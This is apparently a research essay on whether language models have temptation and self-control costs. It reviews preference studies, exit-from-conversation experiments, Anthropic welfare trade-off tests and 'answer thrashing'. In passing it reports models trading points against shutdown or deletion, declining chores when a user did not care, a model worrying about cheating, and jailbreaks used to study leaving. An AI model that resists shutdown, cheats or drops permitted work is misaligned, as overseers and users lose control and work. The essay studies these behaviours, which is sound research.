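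The program has no self-control cost, but its ranking of menus doesn't reveal this. By the same formula, a third menu with only the small reward would be worth 0.098, so the program would rank the restricted menu first, the full menu second and the small reward alone last. Toussaert used this ranking to identify self-control types. Here the full menu comes second only because the program picks partly at random and so takes the large reward about one time in six. This is random indulgence, and reading the code is enough to tell it from a self-control cost, without forecasts or payments.

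So even consistently choosing commitment does not by itself show that a system has a self-control cost. This also applies to an AI agent that gives up one of its actions in advance.

### Is it only a learned response to delays?

One might object that the pigeons don't commit in any interesting sense. A bird learns over many trials which key leads to more food, allowing for the wait, and pecks it, so "commitment" is just a flattering word for ordinary conditioning. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* gives this view some support by simulating a learner that has no foresight. At first the learner rarely waits. Sometimes it waits and then takes the larger reward by chance, so the state in between gradually gains value of its own, and it eventually comes to wait. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don’t Let Me Do That!*, accept that commitment could arise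 in the same way, from reinforcement alone, without any conscious anticipation of a change in preference.

The reply is that much human commitment might also be a learned response. People put the ice cream out of sight or walk home by a route that avoids a certain shop, and they may keep doing so because it has worked before, without considering each time what they would otherwise do. An abstract on the website Behaviorist Book Club describes an experiment in which people chose between committing to a large but unlikely reward and a chance of getting to choose later between that reward and a smaller, likelier one. Those who reached the second choice strongly preferred the smaller reward. People went for the later choice when they were likely to reach it, and committed to the large reward when they were not. The pattern matches that of Rachlin and Green's pigeons, with low odds in place of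 long delays. If a learned response to delays disqualifies the birds, it is hard to see why a similar response to odds should count as commitment in people.

This reply works better for habits than for Toussaert's findings. Kurth-Nelson and Redish point out that learned commitment should appear only after repeated experience of the outcomes, whereas commitment that comes from planning could appear in a new situation. Toussaert's subjects ranked their menus before any of them had sat through the task with the story available, so reinforcement during the experiment can't explain their choices. They may have drawn on long experience of other temptations, but they still had to work out that it applied. Distraction should also impair planned commitment but not learned commitment.

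A researcher can run the novelty test on an AI agent by offering it a restricted menu it has not encountered before, but it is harder to say what counts as new for a language model. A model trained on a great deal of human writing has probably processed many descriptions of people locking temptations away, so it might commit at the first offer by following that pattern, without forecasting its own behaviour.

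## Language models choosing between two tasks or outcomes

A preference for a restricted menu means little if the ranking of the options changes from one question to the next. The dieter would give something up to keep fish off the menu because she consistently ranks salad above it. If her ranking changed every time somebody asked, her choice of menu could be random too. So before offering a language model a choice of menus, it makes sense to check whether the model ranks single options consistently and whether that ranking affects what it does.

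### Fitting utilities to thousands of answers

Researchers usually use a paired-choice test, in which they describe two outcomes, label them A and B, and ask the model to reply with only the letter of the one it prefers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave this test to 23 models, using 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Since 500 outcomes make almost 125,000 pairs, they used roughly 9,000 of them. They asked about each of these pairs 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

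They then fitted a utility score to each outcome using a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and it assumes that the model picks whichever outcome draws the higher number. The probability that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

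where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. For example, if the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome about 92 percent of the time. A computer adjusts all the means and standard deviations until these predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

Scores can be fitted to any set of answers, so the test is whether they predict answers left out of the fitting. The scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted 92.0 percent of those answers, compared with 50.3 percent when Mazeika and colleagues replaced the model with one that answered A or B at random. They also looked for cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, and found them in fewer than 1 percent of triples in the largest models. The scores predicted answers better for models that did better on a broad test of knowledge.

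In the same study, larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its prizes, as Gul and Pesendorfer's formula assumes people do. A hyperbolic curve also fit the larger models' discounting of delayed rewards better than an exponential one. In the pigeons, hyperbolic discounting was enough to make a preference reverse as a reward came closer, so a language model that discounts this way could have a reason to commit even if it had no self-control cost.

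Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Their evidence shows that the answers fit together, but it is weaker evidence that the models want anything, because a system that had learned which outcomes people usually call better could also answer consistently. Larger models gave increasingly similar rankings, which the researchers suspect is because the models learned from much the same text. A ranking also applies only to one trained version of a model, because further training can change it. When the researchers trained a small model to answer like a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

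### Which utility does a paired choice measure?

A paired-choice test can give the wrong ranking for predicting menu preferences even if the answers are perfectly consistent. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, choices between options follow u + v, not commitment utility u alone. The dieter's sums are 5 for the burger, 4 for salad and 3 for fish, so the test would rank them in that order, without cycles. But the burger has the lowest commitment utility, so it is the lunch she would least like to be limited to.

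To measure u alone, an experimenter has to ask a person in advance whether she would rather be limited to salad or limited to a burger, which is a choice between two single-option menus. Asking a model about outcomes it will never face may come closer to measuring u, because nothing tempting is available while it answers. Letting a model pick a task and then do it should come closer to measuring u + v. If the two methods gave different rankings, temptation could be the reason, but it could also be that the model's reported preferences have no influence on its behaviour.

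### Rewards that did not improve the work

People often show that they want something by working harder for it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026) describes an experiment testing whether seven language models do the same. The researchers first ran a paired-choice test and found coherent preferences in all seven, most of them unsurprising, such as saving more lives rather than fewer. They then told the models that good work would bring about some of these outcomes.

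This required tasks on which a model can do better by trying harder. Even the strongest plea for effort that the researchers could write made no difference to scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. It did affect scores on four writing tasks: persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English.

The prompt then described a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's text won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of three language models compared the two texts, and the researchers counted the pairs on which all three judges agreed.

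No model wrote reliably better for its preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. If the preferences had motivated the models, texts written for the preferred outcome should have won more often as the gap in utility between the two outcomes grew. The slope of the win rate against that gap was 0.0040 (95 percent confidence interval −0.0123 to 0.0203), which is indistinguishable from zero. Models wrote no better with the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives than with a prompt that mentioned no outcome.

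Other changes to the prompt did affect the writing. The researchers tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length and the share of rare words, and checked how many moved in the direction the judges preferred. About half would do so by chance.

| Change to the prompt | Features that moved in the preferred direction |
|---|---|
| An appeal to make the greatest possible effort | 88.1% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 66.1% |
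| An outcome the model ranks high instead of one it ranks low | 52.5% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.7% |

A commenter under the post objected that the models can probably tell that the scenario is fake. Few sponsors would save pandas because an essay about bike lanes won a prize. The researchers replied that the harmful outcomes, such as funding for biological weapons, appeared in the same kind of prompt and did make the writing worse. They also had two other language models read the tested models' written reasoning, which showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion.

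The first reply shows that the models processed the outcome, but not that they treated it as real. Developers train models to hold back when a request looks harmful, and a model may also hold back in a story. The second reply is better evidence, although a model's written reasoning may leave out a suspicion that affected its answer. The researchers expect that testing the most advanced models this way will need careful prompt design.

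Effort also need not reflect preference. A translator may work equally hard for clients she likes and clients she dislikes. Likewise, a language model trained to do good work for everyone could have preferences that affect which task it picks but not how well it does it. Still, the experiment shows that a high score in a paired-choice test doesn't guarantee that the preference influences anything else the model does. For menus, the more relevant evidence is what a model picks when it has to face the consequences of its choice.

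### Picking a task and then doing it

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate how motivated they were to do each of a large set of tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between a model's first and second ratings of the same tasks. The models gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining code and low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion.

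In separate sessions, the models had to choose one of two tasks and then carry it out. The larger the gap between the two tasks' ratings, the more likely a model was to choose the one it had rated higher. Each pair came up twice. When a model chose the same task both times, that task's rating was on average about 12 points higher than the other's. When it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly, as one would expect if the two tasks were nearly tied.

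This is better evidence of a usable ranking than answers about imaginary outcomes, because the model's choice determined what it did next. But the model may not be ranking tasks by desire. In a reply to a comment that cited these results, *Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggested that a model's rating of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do on it. The data from Nahum and colleagues are consistent with this. Their study collected separate ratings of interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear, and a combined measure of mastery and lack of fear had a correlation of 0.80 with overall motivation. Higher ratings also went with better work (correlations of 0.33 to 0.41), which could mean that models give high ratings to tasks they are good at.

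Before some tasks, the prompt included a promise of a $1,000 reward, a threat of punishment, or a statement that the effort was pointless. When choosing between two tasks, models more often picked the one with the reward or punishment attached, and they strongly avoided the one described as pointless. During the task, the discouraging messages made the models' work worse, but the encouraging ones didn't reliably improve it.

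The two experiments agree more than their titles suggest. In both, promised rewards failed to produce consistently better work, though Nahum and colleagues also report that such promises can change which task a model selects. This is encouraging for menu tests, but it also calls for caution. A model has no use for $1,000, so its selection must have followed the wording of the offer rather than any expected gain. If a researcher asks a model to pay an imaginary price for a restricted menu, its answer may also follow the wording.

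### Preferred rooms, and coins for leaving them

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, gave three of Anthropic's Claude models a longer series of choices. They first asked each model hundreds of times what it would like to talk about. They then placed it in a text-based environment with four rooms, each with 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model, respectively. After a tour of the rooms, the model could move freely between them.

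There were ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, the model explored freely. In the second, entering a room began to cost coins after four letters: 20 for the favourite room, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for the critical room. The model had 200 coins to spend. In the third, rooms paid coins instead, from 2 for the favourite room to 20 for the critical one. The table gives the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room. A model with no preference would average 25 percent.

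| Model | Free exploration | Rooms cost coins | Rooms pay coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42.0% | 36.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.7% | 27.7% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.0% | 27% | 19% |

Opus 4 read more letters in its favourite room than in any other under all three conditions, but only narrowly when the critical room paid ten times as much. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when it explored freely and lost most of it once coins were involved. Sonnet 3.7 showed hardly any preference in the free sessions. When rooms paid, it read 5.8 letters per session in the critical room and 2.3 in its favourite, and it went in and out of the critical room to collect more coins.

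Tagliabue and Dung take the match between stated topics and rooms visited as evidence that researchers can measure preferences in some models. The free sessions support this for the two Claude 4 models. The sessions with coins are harder to interpret, because nobody told the models what the coins were for and the price never limited the models. In every session where Tagliabue and Dung recorded a final balance, Opus 4 still had at least 128 of its 200 coins, but it kept track of its money badly and sometimes behaved as if it had run out.

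One of the paid sessions at first looks like a case of temptation. Opus 4 wrote that it needed to "resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins", banned itself from visiting more rooms, and stayed in the hallway for nearly all of the remaining time. It described growing frustration in its log. It read only seven letters, the fewest in any of the ten sessions.

In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, this would be an attempt to resist, not commitment, because the rooms stayed open and Opus 4 had not traded the full menu for a restricted one. The word "temptation" is weak evidence too, because people often use it when they write about money, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. In another session under the same rules, Opus 4 kept going in and out of the critical room for coins and wrote a noble-sounding justification for it. We might suspect random indulgence if one person had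 behaved this way across two sessions. With separate runs of a model, it is also possible that each run continued the story it had started to write.

The models' reports about themselves were less stable than their choices of room. Tagliabue and Dung also gave the models a 42-item wellbeing questionnaire, scored from 42 to 294. When they asked Opus 4 to answer the same questions with each answer in a code block, its average score rose from 178 to 204.

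A model may give unstable answers and still have some preferences. Some options may be nearly equal in value to it, and minor features of the question can then determine which one it chooses.

### When the position of an option decides

One such feature is the order of the options. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk. For seven models with public weights, they could read the scores each model gives to the answers "A" and "B" just before it replies. The gap between these scores shows how strongly the model leans towards one answer.

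Suppose this gap has two parts, one for position and one for content. If a model favours whatever comes first by 1.4 and favours portfolio X over portfolio Y by 0.5, the first option leads by 1.9 when X comes first and by 0.9 when Y does. The model therefore picks whichever portfolio comes first. Halving the difference between the two gaps removes the effect of position and leaves the 0.5 preference for X. Buchanan and Foster corrected most of their measurements in this way.

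They also counted how often a model picked the same position in both orders, with 180 pairs of each kind per model.

| Pair of portfolios | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and less risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
| Both have about the same value to the model | 42% |

Across 1,260 comparisons, an option's position never decided the choice when one option was clearly better. Position mattered more as the options became closer in value. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to reason step by step before answering, the bias towards the first option grew in three of them and became a bias towards the second in the fourth.

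This is a particular problem for menu tests, because the most interesting comparisons are often close. Toussaert's self-control types, for example, offered only a few cents on average to get the restricted menu. The order in which a prompt lists the restricted and full menus could easily hide a similarly mild preference in a language model, or create the appearance of one.

Buchanan and Foster also tested the effect of adding a third option to the menu that is clearly worse than the other two. In standard choice theory, and in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, this should not affect the choice between the first two, but it shifted the odds between them for all twelve models. Their index equals 1 when the odds stay the same and falls towards 0 as they shift. The lowest average was 0.12, the score for a single comparison in which the odds shift by a factor of about 15. GPT-4o scored 0.30, equivalent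 to a factor of between five and six.

In these tests, adding a third option that was worse in every respect was enough to shift the odds of a model's choice. So if a model chooses differently when a tempting action is available, that alone doesn't show that the action tempts it. But the same twelve models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely gave cyclical answers. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. GPT-4o, for example, had no cycles even though its odds shifted.

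The questions in these tests were mostly about investments and required a single-letter answer, and many of the models were small. Models that reason at length on realistic tasks may behave better or worse.

### Few consistent trade-offs

Self-control costs come in degrees, so it would help to know whether a model's choices change smoothly as the stakes rise. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) tested this in *Beyond Mimicry* with a game in which the model picked 1, 2 or 3 and got that many points, with the goal of maximising them. Picking 3 also had an unwelcome consequence for the model, such as less computing hardware, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. One version replaced this penalty with a reward of free time for picking 2. They ran every version 50 times at each level of severity.

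A model that weighs points against the consequence should pick 3 less often as the severity rises, or stop picking it at some threshold. Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, only 5 clearly showed one of these patterns, 17 showed a weak or erratic response, and 26 showed no response. Claude Opus 4.1 took the points in nearly every scenario and switched only when the consequence was deletion. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this as a safeguard triggered by specific threats rather than a general weighing of harms and benefits.

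The result probably understates some models' capacity for trade-offs. A response counted as a gradual trade-off only if the share of 3s moved in the same direction at every step. With 50 answers per level, a true share of one half has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a smooth decline will often show a small reversal by chance. GPT-4o's response to restrictions on its capabilities had a range of 90 percentage points but was classed as weak because it was not steady enough. The prompt also states that the goal is to get as many points as possible, so a model that ignores the threat may be following instructions.

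Mikaelson and colleagues also considered that a model might avoid shutdown only because it could earn no more points afterwards. They reran the game with a line saying that this was the final round, which should remove that reason. The results did not fit pure point-maximising either. A menu test would need a similar check, since an agent may give up an action only because it would interfere with the agent's task later.

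Two-stage choices may be even less stable. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, had open-weight models divide a sum of money between themselves and another party. Most offered close to half, but they kept more when the prompt presented the same decision as a currency exchange. When the models played a job seeker who accepts or rejects a series of offers, their decisions were harder to fit to any consistent set of preferences. A menu test also has one decision followed by another, so a model that ranks options consistently in one-off questions may not do so in a menu test.

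### Choices that could support a menu ranking

Fitted utilities are a useful first check, because a model that gave cyclical or random answers about single options would not be worth testing further. Several models pass. But a researcher can't derive a menu ranking from these utilities, because they combine u and v, which the theory separates. The model has to choose between the menus themselves, including menus with only one option, before it faces the options in them.

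The choice must also have consequences. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, models had to carry out the task they selected, and a menu test can likewise have the model act from the menu it picked. To get a restricted menu, the model should have to give up something it already uses in its task, such as steps or time, because coins without a purpose and imaginary dollars showed little except how the model responds to the words. Tests that let a model leave a conversation or decline a task partly meet the requirement for consequences, since the model does stop.

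Researchers can rule out position effects by listing the menus in both orders and keeping only the preferences that appear in both. They can rule out the effect that Buchanan and Foster found for inferior options by adding an option that is useless but not tempting. If the model gives up just as much to remove the useless option as to remove the tempting one, temptation does not explain the choice. Probes trained on paired choices could add evidence from inside the model, but any position effects in those choices will carry over to the probes.

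With these precautions, establishing that a model prefers a restricted menu to a full one seems feasible, because the order of preferences was the most reliable finding in these experiments. Measuring its self-control cost would be much harder. That cost is a difference between two temptation utilities, so it depends on how strong the preferences are, and adding a bad third portfolio, which should have been irrelevant, changed their strength.

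## Language models offered a way to leave or decline

In an ordinary chat, a language model can comply with a request or refuse it, but it can't leave, because the user can always send another message. Some researchers and developers have added an exit to this menu, and their tests are the best-documented cases of someone expanding a model's set of actions and recording what it did. Most of these tests measure how often a model leaves. There is much less evidence on the separate question of whether it wants to have that option.

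### An exit from other people's conversations

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models a way to leave a conversation in three versions. The first was a tool, a function the model could call at any point, and the second was a fixed word it could type. In the third, the researchers asked the model after each of its replies whether it would rather continue or switch to a new conversation, then deleted the question and the answer before going on.

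The conversations came from two public collections of people's chats with OpenAI's models. Three open-weight models wrote their own replies to every user message, with the earlier part of the chat as context. Depending on the model and the method, models chose to leave at least once in 0.28 to 32 percent of conversations.

Ensign and colleagues think these rates are too high. The earlier replies in each chat came from a different model, and in a separate test this alone made models up to about four times as likely to leave, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The inserted question about leaving also produced false exits. When a user had been asking for translations or rephrasings, the model sometimes treated the question as the next text to work on. About 22 percent of the exits the researchers checked for Qwen2.5-7B were errors of this kind or similar. After correcting for both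 problems, they estimate a range of 0.06 to 7 percent.

Many of the exits followed harmful requests or abuse. Less expectedly, models also left when the topic was disgusting, when the user insisted on being the assistant, or when the user had corrected a mistake. After one such correction, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that leaving would keep the user from relying on its wrong information. If that was its actual reason, it left for the user's sake, but a model's account of its own reasons may be inaccurate.

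The exit tool also did not end the conversation. The researchers told the models that their answers would help people understand the models' preferences but would not affect the current conversation. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes missed this and called the tool as many as 15 times in a row before doing what the user had asked. A model that took the instruction into account was only answering a question about leaving, because its choice had no effect on the conversation.

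### Wording, order and a useless tool

For some models, the order of the two answers mattered more than the conversation. On a set of harmless prompts, Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, chose to leave 59 percent of the time when the question mentioned leaving first and 11 percent when it mentioned staying first. Researchers cannot correct for this by subtracting a constant, because the effect of position varies. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the first answer on some prompts and the second on others, and Qwen2.5-7B's bias reversed when Ensign and colleagues shortened the question so that it no longer listed being upset or disrespected as reasons to leave.

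They also tried about ten wordings of each method, such as "end this chat" or "disconnect from this user" instead of "switch to a new interaction". The wording affected how often models left but had little effect on which kinds of conversation they left. However, a model left different conversations depending on whether it had a tool, a word to type or a question to answer, and moving the question into its standing instructions produced a fourth pattern. The researchers point out that human preferences also shift with the wording of a question, but a single exit rate is still weak evidence of how much a model wants to leave.

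In one of their side experiments, they gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word. The model used it to avoid answering awkward requests, and wrote that a random word would let it sidestep the issue. Menu tests need a control option that is useless but not tempting. However, an option that looks useless to a researcher can still give a model a way to decline, so researchers have to check how a model uses the control before treating it as neutral.

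### An exit that closes the conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic began letting two of its models end chats in its consumer products when a user is persistently harmful or abusive, according to its *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025). The user can then no longer send messages in that chat, but can immediately start a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

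Anthropic presents the feature mainly as an easy precaution in case its models have morally relevant welfare, which it considers highly uncertain. It cites tests from before the release of Claude Opus 4. The model had a strong preference against harmful tasks, showed apparent distress when real users kept asking for harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations that allowed it.

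Models' use of the exit in finished products is weaker evidence of what they prefer. Anthropic instructs Claude to end a chat only when the user asks, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed. Claude must not end a chat if users might be about to harm themselves or others. Claude may therefore be following these rules whether it stays through abuse or leaves after the third attempt to redirect. Microsoft's Bing Chat also ended conversations, and users complained that it did so too often. Ensign and colleagues attribute this to an automatic filter and to instructions to stop whenever a conversation became confrontational.

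### Using an exit and wanting to have it

When a model leaves a conversation, it makes a choice from a menu. To show that it values having the exit, it would have to choose between menus, by picking a conversation with an exit over the same conversation without one. A model that rarely leaves may still value having the exit.

Suppose that 95 percent of conversations are worth 1 to a model and the other 5 percent are worth −3, that leaving is worth 0, and that the model can tell which kind of conversation it is in. Without an exit, the average conversation is worth 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.8. With one, the model leaves the bad conversations and the average rises to 0.95. The model would give up as much as 0.15 per conversation to have the exit, although it would use it in only one conversation in twenty.

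An agent may also use an exit often and still prefer not to have it. A runner who stops early nearly every time her route passes her front door may ask a friend to drop her ten miles from home so that she won't have the option. So a model that often abandons long tasks when it has an exit may value the exit or be tempted by it.

Leaving could be a form of commitment. Some models left when a user repeated a request that they had already refused. Ending a real chat at that point removes any chance of giving in later, so a model that left because it expected to give in would be choosing a restricted menu. Researchers can't tell from the exits recorded so far whether a model had this motive or simply disliked the conversation. To find out, they would need the model's forecast of what it would do if it stayed, and some cases in which it had to stay, as in Toussaert's experiment.

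### What models would trade for an exit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of that model, describes one test that comes closer to a choice between menus. Anthropic first interviewed the model about what would improve its situation. It then wrote scenarios in which it made each of these changes, and asked models to choose between such a scenario and one in which Claude did some good. The lowest level of helpfulness was saving a user several hours of work, and the lowest level of harmlessness was refusing to write something like an insulting message.

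Mythos Preview chose the change over minor helpfulness 83 percent of the time and over avoiding minor harm 12 percent of the time. The first figure varies with how Anthropic asked the question.

| Model | Plain question | Question from the "model welfare team" | With a note that training may make models undervalue their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
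| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

The card labels the first row's results inconsistently. It first gives 83 percent for the default question, which came from the welfare team, but later gives 91 percent for that question and 83 percent for the one with the note. The table follows the first version because it makes the default result the middle figure in the row, as it is for the other two models (80 and 45 percent).

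Answers were steadier when the framing of the question stayed the same. Anthropic asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and Mythos Preview departed from its most common answer 8 percent of the time. No model did so more than 24 percent of the time. The question can still suggest an answer that a model then gives consistently, and mentioning the welfare team shifted Mythos Preview's answers by 24 percentage points.

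The ability to end interactions came last among the changes. On average, five models chose it over minor helpfulness only 23 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the ability to form lasting relationships. But when Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems, conducted 259 interviews with two intermediate versions of Mythos Preview for the same card, it found that the model reliably mentioned wanting to be able to exit some interactions. Anthropic also let Claude Opus 5 edit the constitution, the document that describes the values the company wants Claude to have. In 59 percent of sessions, the model added a right to refuse or end abusive interactions. These edits may owe much to training, because Anthropic trains its models on the constitution, which already said that Claude should be able to set boundaries in interactions it finds distressing.

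The trade-off test's 23 percent is a better measure of how much the exit matters than a request in an interview, because a request involves giving up nothing and the test at least involves giving up something. It is still imperfect because the choice had no actual consequences, and the user, not the model, would have lost something. The test also compared an exit with an unrelated good deed, whereas a menu test would compare the same conversation with and without the exit.

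It is also unclear whose interests the answers reflect. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that earlier versions of the test often set one user's mild inconvenience against a change that would benefit every copy of Claude and many future users. An unselfish chooser would therefore take the change too.

Anthropic's later results support this objection. Anthropic revised the test in July 2026, after Opus 5 reasoned that it would refuse harmful requests anyway and could therefore pick the welfare change without giving anything up. The newer percentages therefore aren't comparable with those in the table. Opus 5 chose the welfare change in 41 percent of trades, averaged over all levels of helpfulness. In September, Anthropic reported 25 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. When Mythos 5.1 chose the change, it reasoned in 71 percent of responses that the change would be good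 for users. When Anthropic excluded all responses with this kind of reasoning, the rate fell to 13 percent.

### Complying when asked, declining when free to

Eleos also found a pattern that looks more like effort. In interviews, Mythos Preview reported that it would do certain tasks only reluctantly. One version gave "corporate positivity-speak" as an example, and Eleos tested it. The model wrote such texts without protest when a user told it to, but it declined many of these tasks when Eleos told it that the user didn't care whether the work got done. It did not do this with other mundane tasks.

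Here, unlike in the interviews, the model acted on its choice. That matters especially for Mythos Preview, whose reports about harmless tasks only weakly predicted its choices, according to Eleos. The comparison with other mundane tasks also rules out the simplest explanation, that a model skips any work a user doesn't care about. The remaining explanation is that something counts against writing these texts and a user's request outweighs it, and in that sense compliance has a cost.

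A person can dislike a chore and do it anyway because somebody needs it done, without being tempted by anything. The dislike makes the chore itself less attractive, so it belongs in the commitment utility of doing the chore. It is not by itself a self-control cost, which would disappear if the option to decline were removed.

Two imaginary models show why the Eleos test can't distinguish these. For both, writing the text has a commitment utility of 3 if the user wants it and 0 if the user doesn't care, and declining always has a commitment utility of 1. The first model feels no temptation, while the second is tempted to decline, with a temptation utility of 1 for declining and 0 for writing.

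| | Model without temptation | Model tempted to decline |
|---|---|---|
| User wants the text | Writes | Writes |
| User doesn't care | Declines | Declines |
| Value of the menu when the user wants the text | 3 | 2 |
| Value of the same menu without the option to decline | 3 | 3 |

The two models behave identically in both of Eleos's conditions and differ only in the bottom two rows. When the user wants the text, the second model would give up as much as one unit to have the option of declining removed. A researcher would have to offer Mythos Preview that trade to find out whether it resembles the second model.

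Ensign and colleagues found another mix of compliance and avoidance when they used jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its restrictions, on two small Qwen models. As expected, successful jailbreaks made the models refuse less often, but they tended to make them leave more often. Without a jailbreak, the models left without refusing in 0 to 2 percent of cases, compared with up to 34 percent with one. A jailbreak stays in the conversation, so its text may have made leaving seem appropriate. For two of the three methods, the researchers estimated the rate of leaving without refusing by multiplying separate rates for leaving and for not refusing.

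Altering one of the models internally to weaken its refusals made it leave without refusing more often, from 3 percent to as much as 31 percent, though only with some methods. Refusing and leaving therefore seem to be partly separate behaviours, and a model's compliance doesn't show that it would stay if it could leave. These results aren't evidence about the cost of resisting the option to leave, because a model that leaves isn't resisting it.

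### More options or fewer

A model that wants an exit has what Kreps called a preference for flexibility. In the example with good and bad conversations, having both options is worth 0.95, having only the option to continue is worth 0.8, and having only the option to leave is worth 0. The full menu is better than either of its parts, which violates set betweenness, as do the rankings of Toussaert's subjects who liked the full menu best. Wanting an exit is the opposite of wanting commitment, so however much a model would give up for an exit, that would not be evidence of temptation or of a self-control cost.

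Claude Mythos 5 has given the standard reason for valuing flexibility, which is uncertainty about future needs. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it was 3.5 times as willing to choose the ability to end an abusive conversation for another copy of Claude as for itself. When it declined the ability for itself, it typically reasoned that it was unlikely to need it. It was less certain whether the other copy would need it, and mentioned that the option had value even if the copy never used it. The model may also have been more willing to ask on another's behalf, since its overall rate of choosing such changes was 19 percent for itself and 27 percent for another copy.

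Some reports about Claude Opus 5 suggest a preference for commitment instead. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes posts from AI Digest and from Shoshannah Tekofsky of the AI Village, a project that sets AI agents to work on open-ended goals. The posts describe Opus 5 as worried that it might cheat, wanting external checks on its work, and drawn to goals where somebody could catch it cheating. Mowshowitz compares this to the prayer not to be led into temptation.

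Of the cases here, this one comes closest to wanting a temptation removed, but the evidence is informal. External checks leave cheating available but make it less worthwhile, like the blackout that followed the small reward in Green and Rachlin's experiment with pigeons. The posts don't mention the agent giving anything up to get the checks. Tekofsky also worries that the agents that look most aligned in this way are just the best test takers. If so, Opus 5 may ask for checks because it has learned that evaluators approve of them.

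## Answer thrashing: a model pulled toward an answer it has found to be wrong

Opus 5 reportedly worried about cheating that it might do later, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had trouble with something it was doing at the time. During training, Opus 4.6 worked out the answer to a problem, kept writing a different one, complained about this, and then submitted the wrong answer. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing and had already seen it in Claude Opus 4.5. The behaviour is a natural place to look for a self-control cost inside a language model, because the complaints read like those of a person losing a struggle with temptation and Anthropic also examined the model's activations.

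### Working out 24 and writing 48

In the example Anthropic published, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It reduced the problem to −½ × area = −12, so the area is 24. The model first wrote 48, then did the multiplication and got 24, then announced a final answer of 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", but made the same mistake several more times. It blamed the error on a demon, decided to accept 48, then reversed that decision. In the solution it submitted, one line correctly derives 24 and the next gives the area as 48.

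The proposed cause is that this problem had a wrong label, the stored answer that reinforcement learning uses to decide which attempts to reward. Opus 4.6 therefore got a higher reward for answering 48 than for answering 24, which made 48 more likely on this problem whatever reasoning came before it. Training on other problems presumably preserved its arithmetic, so it could still work out 24. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and saw no distress of this kind when people used the model for ordinary work in a pilot.

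Two methods for examining activations support this explanation. An attribution graph traces an output back to the features that contributed to it. For the answer "48", the graph led to a feature that pushes the model towards saying "48", and this feature was already active while the model was processing the problem statement, before it had calculated anything. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. It described the activations at one point in the problem statement as a classic geometry problem whose "standard answer is 48".

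This is good evidence that the model had memorised the wrong answer, although it comes from a single episode and an oracle's descriptions can be wrong. The text of the episode also fits this explanation, since the model mostly wrote 24 just after spelling out the multiplication and 48 when stating a final answer, which is where a memorised answer would come up.

### A desire for 48, or a habit of writing it

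Anthropic later found thrashing in about one in 10,000 of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts. It estimates that this is around 70 percent less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly one in 3,000 for the older model. Wrong labels did not explain all of the new cases, because Mythos Preview also thrashed on variable names in code, repeatedly writing a name other than the one it was trying to write. Anthropic now thinks many kinds of memorised sequences can cause the behaviour.

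It is hard to see why a model would want a particular variable name. People make similar mistakes in January, when they write last year's date, notice the error, and repeat it on the next form, but we wouldn't say the old year tempts them. A wrong label is a slightly different case because the model was rewarded for answering 48, and a reward is closer to what we usually mean by a temptation. But a reward in training can change which outputs are likely without leaving behind anything that the model pursues while it works on the problem.

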